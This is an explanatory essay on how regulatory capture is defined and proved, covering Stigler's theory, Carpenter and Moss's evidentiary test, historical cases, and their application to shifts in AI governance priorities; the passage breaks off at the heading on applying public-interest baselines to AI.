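# Signs of regulatory capture and how far they can be observed in AI governance

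## What regulatory capture is and how Stigler inferred it

Regulatory capture occurs when an interested party deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. That party is usually the regulated industry, but a trade body, union, campaign group or funder may also have enough at stake in a policy to try. Regulation means the binding rules a government sets for private conduct and the work of applying them through licences, inspections and fines. A legislature typically passes a broad law and leaves the detail to an agency, a permanent body of officials responsible for a field such as medicines or banking. *Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow and Noll, 1981) describes how such agencies can set prices, restrict entry to a market and control what firms produce and how. A company's profits may depend heavily on how officials use those powers.

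Companies and other groups therefore try to influence the officials. They lobby directly by meeting with legislators and agency staff, sending them studies and suggested wording, and giving money to election campaigns. They can also take part formally through public comment. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone for a set period, and responds to the main points before it issues the final text. Noll and Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen*, describe the elaborate rules about participation and evidence that agencies must follow when making decisions. Those rules are meant to serve fairness and the public interest, but most of the people who take part are advocates with an economic stake in the result. Their participation is not improper in itself, since officials need to hear from the firms that will have to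 comply, but it makes capture harder to diagnose because capture happens through the same channels.

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies and voluntary arrangements through which governments try to direct how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. A priority shift is a change in which AI risks or goals a government body works on, and can be seen in its mandate, budget, staff, rules or output. In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics with opposite views on AI sometimes attribute such shifts to capture. The methods for judging this accusation come from studies of older industries, beginning with railroads.

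The US Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington published an article on the Commission's decline and its relations with the railroads, and in 1955 Marver Bernstein extended the criticism to independent commissions in general. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that both relied on an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the Commission's abolition, because with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not whether the Commission went on to behave that way.

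Most economists of the time saw government as a benevolent planner that stepped in where markets failed, for instance over pollution, monopoly or buyers who could not judge what they were buying. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) traces this view to the British economist Cecil Pigou. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, began to doubt it after he and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. He wanted to know why regulation existed and lasted if it did not serve its intended purpose.

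### The market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler proposed that "as a rule" an industry acquires its own regulation, and that the rules operate mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product with sellers and buyers. He allowed exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He never used the words "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but almost everyone who writes about capture cites it.

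The state can sell the use of its power to coerce, which no private citizen or company has. An industry can use that power in four ways. It can ask for money directly, as American airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies through 1968. It can ask the state to keep out new rivals. It can ask the state to act against substitutes, as butter producers would like it to do with margarine, or to support complements, as airlines do when they back subsidies for airports. And it can ask the state to fix prices, which firms in a crowded industry struggle to maintain on their own.

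Stigler thought that a politically strong industry would usually prefer control of entry to cash, and he used oil import quotas to explain why. The quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a direct payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. But a cash subsidy attracts new refiners who claim a share of it, whereas restrictions on entry keep the benefit with existing firms. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines and had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938. In trucking, applicants were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1967. Capture that adds rules to protect established firms from competitors is called entry-barrier capture, and it is the kind Stigler had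 in mind throughout.

Stigler explains why a democracy would agree to any of this by contrasting voting with shopping. A traveller chooses between train and plane one trip at a time and bears the result alone, whereas a voter chooses rarely, among parties that each stand for hundreds of policies, and the outcome binds everybody. One vote hardly ever decides anything, so the voter has little reason to study oil quotas. The $5 billion came to roughly $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, which gave them little reason to organise a campaign. In the volume by Lancieri and colleagues, Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague and later critic, explains the same step using ideas from Anthony Downs and Mancur Olson. Downs's idea of "rational ignorance" is that consumers sensibly do not bother to learn what is at stake for them. Olson observed that a small group organises more easily than a large one,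 because each member of a large group is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign and enjoy the result anyway. Producers are few and have a lot at stake, so they know what to ask for and can join forces to get it.

Legislators face the same imbalance. If a representative turns down ten industries, Stigler reasoned, each has a strong motive to work for a more accommodating successor, while the public that gained from the ten refusals barely notices them. In return for favorable regulation, industries offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. Resources include campaign contributions, a businessman's time running a fund-raising committee, and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because every company hires lawyers, so a company can easily reward a congressman by sending work to his law firm, whereas it would have to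 bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

In Stigler's account, an industry does not get everything it wants from regulation. Small firms have votes too, and the oil quota system gave the smallest refineries an allowance equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. Legal procedure is slow and expensive, and outsiders intervene, as towns do when a railroad wants to close a line that loses money. Stigler also admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he suggested only as a plausible guess that more concentrated industries spend more on legislation.

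### Trucks and licences

Stigler then tried the theory on data, twice. The first test used state limits on the weight of trucks. In the 1920s and early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, mostly on short routes, and by the early 1930s every state restricted their size and weight. If interest groups shaped those limits, the differences between states should follow the strength of the groups. He fitted an equation of this form:

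$$W = a + bF + cH + dR$$

$W$ is a state's weight limit in thousands of pounds in 1932–33, $F$ is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers, $H$ is the average distance in miles that railroads hauled freight, and $R$ is the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. Stigler expected all three coefficients to be positive. Farmers who owned trucks would insist on permission to run heavy ones. Railroads with long hauls had less to fear from trucks and would resist them less. The public, worried about damage to the roads, would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads were better.

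For four-wheel trucks, in 48 states, all three coefficients were positive and statistically significant, as Stigler expected, and together the variables accounted for half of the variation in the limits. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the variables accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and road quality had a t value of 1.15. (A t value is a coefficient divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually look for about 2.) Stigler wrote that the three variables were significant and did not mention that road quality was an exception. The six-wheel equation also left out Texas and Louisiana, which set their limits by payload instead of total weight. He had cited these two states as cases beyond dispute. Both allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station,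 but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

Stigler's second test concerned occupational licensing, where a state requires a licence to work as, say, a barber or a dentist. Licensing keeps people out of a trade, so the theory predicts that politically stronger trades will have obtained it sooner. For each of 11 occupations, Stigler compared the year in which each state first regulated entry with two measures of strength: the occupation's share of the state's workforce, and the fraction of its members who lived in large cities, where organising is easier. Of the 22 resulting coefficients, nine were significant and had the predicted sign, if two with t values below 2 are counted. The rest were not significant and often had the wrong sign. The share of variation explained ranged from under 1 per cent for embalmers to 33 per cent for veterinarians. Stigler called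 the results "not robust" and blamed crude data, which was partly fair. He had used 1930 figures for each state's barbers, although 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910.

Stigler found what he called a "modicum" of further support by comparing licensed and unlicensed professions as of 1960. Members of licensed professions earned more on average ($8,741 against $5,768), and fewer of them worked for businesses, which would have had reason to oppose a licence. But the size of a profession and its concentration in cities, which he had also examined in the first exercise, made no difference here.

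### Inferring the purpose from the result

The way Stigler reasoned from his numbers is a bigger problem than their weakness. When he reprinted the essay in a 1975 book, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, one learns what a law is for by finding out who gained from it. The method is attractive because legislators announce noble purposes for all sorts of laws, and private motives rarely appear in the record. Carpenter and Moss say that a generation of economists adopted it without much criticism.

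The truck results show the problem with this inference. A long average rail haul may mean that a state's railroads did not feel threatened by trucks. It may also mean, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that the state was sparsely populated. Goods then travel far by rail, and a heavy truck on an empty road endangers fewer people, which is a good public reason to allow it. Both accounts predict the positive coefficient that Stigler found. The data in his appendix do not settle which is right. The longest hauls were in Wyoming, Arizona and Kansas, as the density explanation predicts. But Vermont and Maine, which were not densely populated either, had the shortest hauls of all and low weight limits, which fits Stigler's explanation better. The original equation also did not cleanly test private motives against public ones, because it included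 road quality to represent the public's concern for the highways, and for four-wheel trucks that variable had a higher t value than the railroad one.

Consumer protection is also a plausible explanation for licensing. Patients and clients often cannot tell a competent practitioner from a dangerous one, and a licence may help them. This benefit is greatest in cities and in states where the occupation is large, because more people there practise and use the service. Legislatures might therefore have introduced licensing first in the same places whether they cared only about consumers or wanted to favour the occupation.

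Carpenter has shown that even an agency with no bias can favour established firms. In his model (summarised in ProMarket, 2021), a regulator has to approve products without being sure how safe they are, and learns from experience. It has seen many products from older companies and few from newcomers, so it is less uncertain about the older companies and treats them better on average. This looks like favouritism, even though nobody has lobbied for it. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did. An office that tests AI models could come to favour large developers for the same reason, because it had tested more of their models.

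The economist Roger Noll saw a more general problem, which Carpenter and Moss quote with approval. Any regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, and usually an organisation that represents them. If gaining from a rule proved that the gainers had arranged it, every rule would be captured, and the theory would be a tautology that no evidence could contradict.

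Still, the habit is easy to fall into. Carpenter and Moss cite W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on workplace cotton dust once they had complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but rules also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public likes them. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his own chapter in the same book, Carpenter adds that a correlation between an industry's wishes and an agency's decisions may reflect plain representation, or an issue on which the industry and the public agree.

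Firms also sometimes misjudge their own advantage, or see it differently from the economists. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that the established drug companies stood to gain most from the American medicines laws of 1938 and 1962, but fought both hard. Peltzman also concedes, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that capture fits trucking and licensing well enough, but that the environmental and other social regulation spreading when Stigler published is much harder to explain that way.

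Stigler may well have been right about the trucks. According to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long opposed such rules, pressure and lawsuits from the railroads were the main forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California began to regulate them only after the railroads had sued its commission. In Arkansas, according to another Cato Institute account, barbers and their allies campaigned for a licensing law for a couple of years, and some of them wrote to ask for the enforcement jobs soon after the state created the new board. Such evidence shows people acting to get a rule, which a comparison of weight limits cannot show.

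In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers on a plan to let railroads and truckers compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied against it, while the railroads and shippers who would have gained from it did little. The plan ended after Gerald Ford, then House Republican minority leader, called a meeting at the White House and explained that most members had a few truckers and a branch of the union in their districts. Four years later, Ford was president, inflation was high and the railroads were costing the government billions. He made the same reform a priority, and all of it became law within five years. Peltzman, writing in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues, concludes that the theory is poor at explaining when regulation begins or ends, but much better at explaining why an industry will get a hearing once an agency exists.

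Stigler still has a good account of why capture is likely. Where a few firms have a great deal at stake and most of the public is not following the subject, one should expect the firms to seek favours and often obtain them, which is a reason to investigate. If a government drops a planned AI rule and the largest developers save money as a result, the saving shows who had a motive, but the developers would save just as much if officials had dropped the rule because it was badly designed. To distinguish capture from a sound decision, one needs some account of what the public interest required and evidence of what the developers did to move the decision away from it. Carpenter and Moss later proposed roughly this standard.

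## What Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when commentators on the left and right were blaming capture for bad mortgages, oil spills and mine explosions. Carpenter and Moss thought many of these claims were plausible, but hardly any came with thorough evidence. Their definition requires the industry to act intentionally and to divert regulation from the public interest consistently or repeatedly. It covers both the law and how officials apply it, so an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency.

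They conclude that anyone who alleges capture ought to provide three things:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning a stated account of what would serve the public that could turn out to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that baseline and toward the interest of the industry;
- intent and action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

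The baseline has to be open to refutation, because someone who defines the public interest as whatever the industry opposes will find capture wherever the industry wins. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economists as possible accounts of the public interest, but they do not say which to use. In a later ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests the goals that Congress wrote into law. He adds that a rule whose costs exceed its benefits may just be a bad rule rather than a result of capture.

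Intent and action mean that the industry, or part of it, pushed for the policy actively and knowingly. The push must also have made a difference. If a company lobbies hard for something the government was going to do anyway, it has tried to capture the policy but not succeeded. The push need not be the only cause, since "appreciable part" allows for a minister's own convictions, a budget crisis or an election to have contributed too.

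Carpenter and Moss reject motive as a substitute for this evidence. They give the example of neighbours who hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before someone kills the father. The police have good reason to investigate the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument. Motive is an especially poor guide in regulation because nearly every rule costs some company money, so some company nearly always has a motive to change it. Evidence that the industry gained, which Stigler relied on, is not enough either, because an agency may also drift from its purpose or make a mistake that happens to suit the industry. Scholars usually cannot run an experiment to rule out these explanations, so Carpenter and Moss ask them to say openly which of the three parts they have not shown, and reserve the term "gold standard" for a diagnosis that has all three.

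### Adding rules and removing them

Stigler worried about capture that creates barriers to entry. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. They can do this through the wording of a rule, its application or its enforcement. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Banks can also choose a legal form that puts them under the least demanding regulator. Carpenter and Moss list such moves as plausible instances of corrosive capture but do not apply their own test to them.

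In *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter write that corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the older kind. Since the 1970s governments have written many health, safety and environmental rules that apply across industries, and companies mostly want those rules to cost less. The judge Richard Posner, who contributed a chapter, agrees about the change but thinks the word "capture" no longer fits, because companies that fight an environmental agency from outside have not taken control of it. He thinks scholars should perhaps retire the word.

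Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when elected politicians do it than when an agency acts alone, because voters have had a chance to approve or punish the politicians. By that reasoning, a government that campaigned on cutting AI rules and then cuts them is less likely to be captured than an agency that stops enforcing rules still in force. The two kinds of capture could also lead to opposite AI policies. A costly licence for anyone who trains a large model might protect established developers from newcomers, while repealing a duty to test models might save the same developers money. A critic who alleges capture therefore has to say which kind, because a company's support for a rule would be evidence of one and its opposition evidence of the other.

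### Strong and weak capture

Capture also varies in how much harm it does. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They call it weak if the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than it would be without any. In their concluding chapter they put the distinction into a simple inequality. Let $B$ be the benefits of a regulation, $K$ its costs, and $C$ the benefits lost or costs added because of capture. Let $\eta$ be the smallest net benefit, zero or more, that makes a policy worth having. Capture is strong when

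$$B - K - C < \eta$$

Suppose that, without capture, a rule would bring benefits of $B = 100$ and costs of $K = 40$, in some unit of money, and that any net benefit above zero makes it worthwhile, so $\eta = 0$. It would then be worth 60. If capture costs the public 25, the rule is still worth 35, so capture is weak and repealing the rule would lose that 35. If capture costs 70, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, so capture is strong. The dividing line between weak and strong capture is $C' = B - (\eta + K)$, which is 60 here. A stricter cutoff of $\eta = 20$ would lower it to 40.

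Strong capture is therefore different from extensive capture. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 95 has a net benefit of only 5, so a small favour worth 10 to an industry makes it harmful. Where the benefits are very large, officials could serve the industry in almost everything they do and still leave the public better off. But Moss and Carpenter expect strong and extensive capture to occur together in practice, and suspect that capture of this kind is rare.

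The distinction between strong and weak capture was meant to stop people from treating every sign of capture as a reason to abolish the agency. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, finds it useful for this reason. He writes in *Corralling Capture* that strong capture might justify abolishing departments or having Congress delegate less to them, while weak capture calls for smaller changes to how agencies are designed or how courts review them.

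The inequality fits corrosive capture less well. If companies persuade an agency to drop the rule in the example altogether, the public loses the whole 60 and ends up where it would be with no regulation. The case therefore falls on the dividing line and does not count as strong capture, however much the rule was worth. Carpenter and Moss partly allow for this by saying that the remedy for strong corrosive capture is usually a new framework, not repeal. But the formula measures whether the remaining regulation is worth keeping, and in AI governance the complaint is often that a government abandoned a rule or never wrote one.

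### Radio, oil and airlines

The US Federal Radio Commission started work in March 1927 and drew up a new allocation of frequencies, power and hours for all 732 existing broadcasting stations (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). That year it decided not to widen the broadcasting band, although a wider band would have made room for more stations. The economist Thomas Hazlett and others presented this decision as a classic case of capture, arguing that the existing stations wanted no new competitors and the Commission obliged them.

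Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record for their chapter *Capturing History* (2014). They found that engineers feared interference from new channels, manufacturers feared that a wider band would make existing radios obsolete, and amateur operators did not want to lose more frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of widening the band. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach points out that Hazlett had relied heavily on a single source, *Radio Broadcast*. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* (Moss and Lackow, 2008), an earlier version of the research, argues more generally that anyone testing a theory on a historical case should look as hard for evidence against it as for evidence supporting it.

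Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero". Some broadcasters opposed a wider band and stood to gain from keeping it narrow, so both a motive and a benefit existed. But there is no sign that they put improper pressure on the Commission, and they had little need to, since nearly everyone else was asking for the same decision. Hazlett still holds his view of the period. According to a Hoover Institution review, he disputes in a later book that chaos on the airwaves made the Commission necessary, but that dispute is about why Congress created the Commission, not who wanted a wider band.

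The Minerals Management Service looks much more like a captured regulator. This agency of the US Department of the Interior leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected what they owed the government and supervised the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Less than two years earlier, the department's inspector general had reported that nine of 19 accused employees had taken gifts from the industry, including trips and event tickets, and that two of them had been in sexual relationships with industry contacts. In his chapter on the agency, *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Christopher Carrigan grants that at first glance it was "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history".

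Carrigan nevertheless doubts that capture explains the spill. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that the misconduct took place largely in the Colorado-based unit that collected revenue, while most of the safety regulators worked near the Gulf, particularly in Louisiana. But Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 *New York Times* article about an official inquiry that found fraternizing and drugs at the agency's Louisiana office.

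Carrigan's evidence about elected politicians is stronger. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. Regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, and that one mostly concerned drilling on land. Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases in 1995, and in 2006 it told the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, most of which had been off limits. Presidents Bush and Obama both opened more of the sea to exploration. Public opinion had moved the same way. In an April 1990 Gallup poll, Americans who put the environment before economic growth outnumbered those who chose growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. Offshore drilling also had a reassuring record, with about 121,000 barrels spilled in the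 35 years before 2010.

An agency that put production first was therefore doing roughly what Congress, two presidents and much of the public wanted. This is good evidence that oil companies had not diverted the agency from its instructions, but weaker evidence that they had not captured Congress. The industry supported the push for production, and if its lobbying brought about the laws of 1995 and 2006 at the public's expense, Congress would be the captured body under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Opinion polls and counts of hearings cannot establish whether that happened.

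Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their test. Stigler had cited the Board's refusal to admit new trunk airlines. The harm to the public is well supported. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, wrote of "nearly overwhelming evidence" that regulation had made fares much higher than necessary and held back a mass market in air travel. At a 1975 Senate hearing, Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, blamed the way the Board used its discretion and said that regulators had generally used theirs in favour of the companies they oversaw.

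But Baker was describing a pattern, which does not show what the airlines did to produce it. Carpenter and Moss concede that proof of such action "remains elusive". The Board may have sincerely believed that competition would harm the airlines and their passengers. Levine's *Revisionism Revised?* later suggested that bad regulation may come from mistakes, because the government went on to deregulate airlines, trucking and several other industries, which capture theory had not predicted. Wallach, drawing on a 1985 history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, adds that the heads of the commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves, and that the industries resisted surprisingly little. An agency fully under the airlines' control would hardly have begun to dismantle their protection, although one that had favoured them for decades might have changed course under new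 leaders.

### Who has to prove what

If even the airline case falls short, the standard may be too high. Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (Lodge, 2014), a favourable review, also says that it sets a high barrier. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but believe that false diagnoses are far more common and do more damage at present, because they erode trust in government and encourage people to abolish useful agencies. Their standard is somewhat at odds with their own suspicion that a limited amount of weak capture is fairly widespread, since a test that almost no case can pass will miss most of it.

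Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest University, proposes in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012) that observers should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour. He reasons that many American statutes require an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable given the costs and other considerations, while companies, he assumes, want the rules to be as lenient as possible. An agency that keeps choosing what they propose is therefore probably giving the public less protection than Congress asked for. The burden of proof then shifts to the agency or the companies, who can rebut the presumption by showing that these policies were the best the agency could do under its mandate.

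Shapiro considers the Minerals Management Service a clear case of capture, because industry had considerable influence and the agency obviously failed. Under his rule, the agency would use Carrigan's evidence to defend itself. But Shapiro and Carrigan disagree less than they appear to, since Shapiro also observes that the agency had a mandate both to promote drilling and to make it safe, and that an agency may fail the public simply by carrying out a defective mandate.

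Shapiro's presumption works best where a statute sets a demanding goal. Where a body that works on AI has no such statute, its agreement with developers is much weaker evidence of capture, because nobody can assume that the law required more than the developers wanted. Companies may also agree with officials because they request only what they expect to get. But Shapiro is right that capture can do great harm even if it is rare, and that outsiders can seldom see inside an agency or a company. It seems reasonable to use his presumption to decide which cases deserve an investigation, and Carpenter and Moss's test to decide what the investigation has proved. Demanding documents because of a mistaken suspicion does little damage, while closing an agency because of one may do a great deal.

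Scholars find the stricter test hard to keep to, even in the book that proposed it. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, contributed a chapter on rules the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where business had long been disproportionately involved and had consistently got its way against other political actors. Wallach objects that she gave no account of the public interest, and that her data would look the same if business had simply made better arguments.

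In a later study of capture accusations, *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups about 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave all the groups the same definition of capture, but groups that had taken part in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, and those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say it was. A campaign group or company that calls the government captured after losing a fight over AI policy may be right, but it would quite likely say so even if it were wrong.

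Engstrom questions the concept of capture itself. He argues that almost anyone can present almost any policy as serving the public, so the baseline will always be open to dispute. He also finds little solid evidence that well-organised industries systematically defeat the public, since broad and poorly organised interests often do well and concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. He thinks cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook, is hard to distinguish from the ordinary competition of ideas.

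But Engstrom allows that scholars may have missed capture because they have mostly studied rulemaking, which happens largely in public view. He worries more about small decisions such as whether to bring a case, because American courts have long declined to review an agency's choice not to enforce. His example is the lawsuits that private citizens bring on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The Justice Department decides case by case whether to join these suits, and until Engstrom built a large dataset of them, even Congress had no overall picture of those decisions. An AI regulator that quietly chose not to investigate a company would leave a similarly thin record, so a lack of evidence of capture there would be only mildly reassuring.

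### Grading the evidence

Most evidence of capture is worth something without being proof. One way to say how much is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a sign if capture occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it if capture did not occur. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds of capture by the ratio:

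$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{capture})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no capture})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer puts the probability of capture at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25, before looking at a case. The observer then learns that officials met the largest company in the industry shortly before they changed a policy. Such meetings might come before 90 per cent of captured decisions, but also before 60 per cent of the others, because officials need to talk to the companies they regulate. A meeting would then be 1.5 times as likely before a captured decision as before any other, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability of capture to only about 27 per cent.

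An internal company document would be much stronger evidence of capture if it set out a plan to remove a safety rule that the company knew to be worthwhile and described how officials had agreed to help. If investigators would find such a document in 30 per cent of captured cases and 3 per cent of others, finding one would multiply the odds of capture by 10, to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71 per cent.

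Political scientists use similar reasoning in process tracing, a method for finding the cause of a single event by looking for the traces that each possible explanation would have left. In a "hoop test", they look for a sign that an explanation must leave if it is true. Finding the sign adds little support, but its absence is strong evidence against the explanation. In a "smoking-gun test", they look for a sign that other explanations would be unlikely to leave. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against it. The meeting in the example is close to a hoop test. If it had never taken place, the probability of capture would fall from 20 to about 6 per cent. The document is closer to a smoking gun. If a search did not find it, the probability would fall only to about 15 per cent.

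None of these percentages comes from data, and nobody has measured how often captured and uncaptured agencies meet companies. The ratio is still useful because estimating it requires an accuser to consider how often the same sign would appear without capture, which depends on the other possible explanations. Existing stations' support for the Radio Commission's decision would be suspicious if everyone else had opposed it, but it is very weak evidence of capture because the engineers, manufacturers and amateurs wanted the same thing.

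Three independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability of capture from 20 to about 46 per cent. But a company that meets officials often will usually also send them studies and suggest wording, so an observer who counts the meetings, studies and wording as three separate signs may be counting one close relationship three times.

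## Departure from the public interest in AI priorities

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is a baseline for the public interest. To set one, the accuser has to answer what Engstrom describes as a counterfactual question, namely what officials would have done if they had been serving the public. This was fairly easy for airlines, because hardly anyone wanted higher fares for their own sake. It is harder for AI, because governments want the technology to be safe, fair, profitable and preferably ahead of other countries', and a small office that takes up one of these aims will usually have less time for the rest.

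Most attempts to measure departure from the public interest use one of three baselines: the purpose a legislature wrote into the law, a calculation of costs and benefits to society, or the choices that democratic majorities make repeatedly.

### Statutes, welfare and majorities

Carpenter proposed the statutory baseline in an essay for The Regulatory Review's series *Rooting Out Regulatory Capture* (2016). He admits that the public interest is hard to define, but suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged. Capture then means that special interests have shaped policy to advance the industry's interests rather than the intent of the statute. Applying this definition requires the text of the law, some evidence of what legislators meant by it and a record of what the agency did, but not a theory of what is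 good for society.

Carpenter places capture on a spectrum because agencies can stray from a statute by a little or a lot. At the strong end, the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. He puts the regulation of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at the weak end. He uses "strong" and "weak" somewhat differently in his book with Moss, where the distinction depends on whether the public would be better off without the regulation.

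Carpenter is less sure who should do the measuring. Courts already judge whether agencies have followed the law, but he thinks they are badly placed to decide whether an industry's influence amounts to capture. Few systematic studies separate departures from the public interest that industry pressure caused from those with other causes. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside American agencies, have the right powers but probably not the time. Universities take money from companies and governments. He would like an executive order to set out clear criteria, and perhaps a capture "index" for reviewing agencies' decisions, because officials tend to respond when they know someone will review their work against a particular standard.

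The statutory baseline fails if the industry has already influenced the statute. State legislatures created most of the truck limits and occupational licences that Stigler studied, so an official who enforced them faithfully would have passed Carpenter's test while serving the railroads or the barbers. Carpenter was aware of this problem, and *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* notes that his chapter on detecting capture uses separate indicators for capture of the statute and capture of the agency.

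A welfare calculation avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the legislature wanted. American agencies already have to produce something like it. According to the Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis*, an order issued by President Clinton requires them to estimate the costs and benefits of a range of alternatives for every economically significant rule, including having no rule. The center, which is generally sceptical of regulation, complains that agencies often fail to do so.

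For AI, the difficulty lies in the inputs. Suppose a government requires developers to test large models for dangerous abilities. Let $L$ be the loss from a serious accident, $\Delta p$ the amount by which testing reduces the yearly probability of one, and $K$ the yearly cost of testing, including the value of useful products that it delays. The duty is worth keeping if

$$\Delta p \times L > K$$

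If an accident would cause a loss of $500 billion and required testing costs $2 billion a year, testing has to reduce the annual probability of an accident by at least 0.4 percentage points to be worth its cost. An observer who thinks it reduces the probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent will value the duty to test at $2.5 billion a year and see its repeal as a loss to the public. Another, who thinks accidents are ten times rarer and that testing also prevents half of them, will value it at $250 million a year and see repeal as overdue. These numbers are invented, but real ones would be hard to find because nobody has a long record of such accidents. Both observers have a baseline that could turn out to be wrong, as Carpenter and Moss require, but it may take a long time to find out.

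The third baseline, the choices of majorities, needs a record of elections, legislative votes and public opinion over several years. Carpenter and Moss connect this baseline to James Madison, who distinguished the permanent interests of the whole community from those of a faction and thought even a majority could be a faction. They therefore give more weight to repeated choices than to a single vote or a burst of anger after a scandal.

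Polls on AI show why this baseline can settle only broad questions. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A government that dropped all such rules could hardly claim to be following public opinion. But it could not learn from these answers whether to require a licence, which risks to test for first or how much delay to accept. Majorities for strict rules are also common in other fields. Carpenter and Moss cite a 2011 Harris poll in which 73 per cent of Americans wanted stricter regulation of food safety, 69 per cent wanted it for banks and 54 per cent for health and safety at work.

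Election results may also conflict with polls. The Republican Party won the presidency in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, though few people can have voted on that promise alone. Wallach describes a similar problem with mine safety. Critics thought that mining companies controlled the American mine-safety agency, because it seemed to become strict only after accidents. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer proposed instead that the agency followed changes in politics, and that much of what looked like capture was "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". Someone who defines the public interest as what majorities vote for would not call that a departure from it, even if more miners were hurt.

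### Applying the baselines to AI

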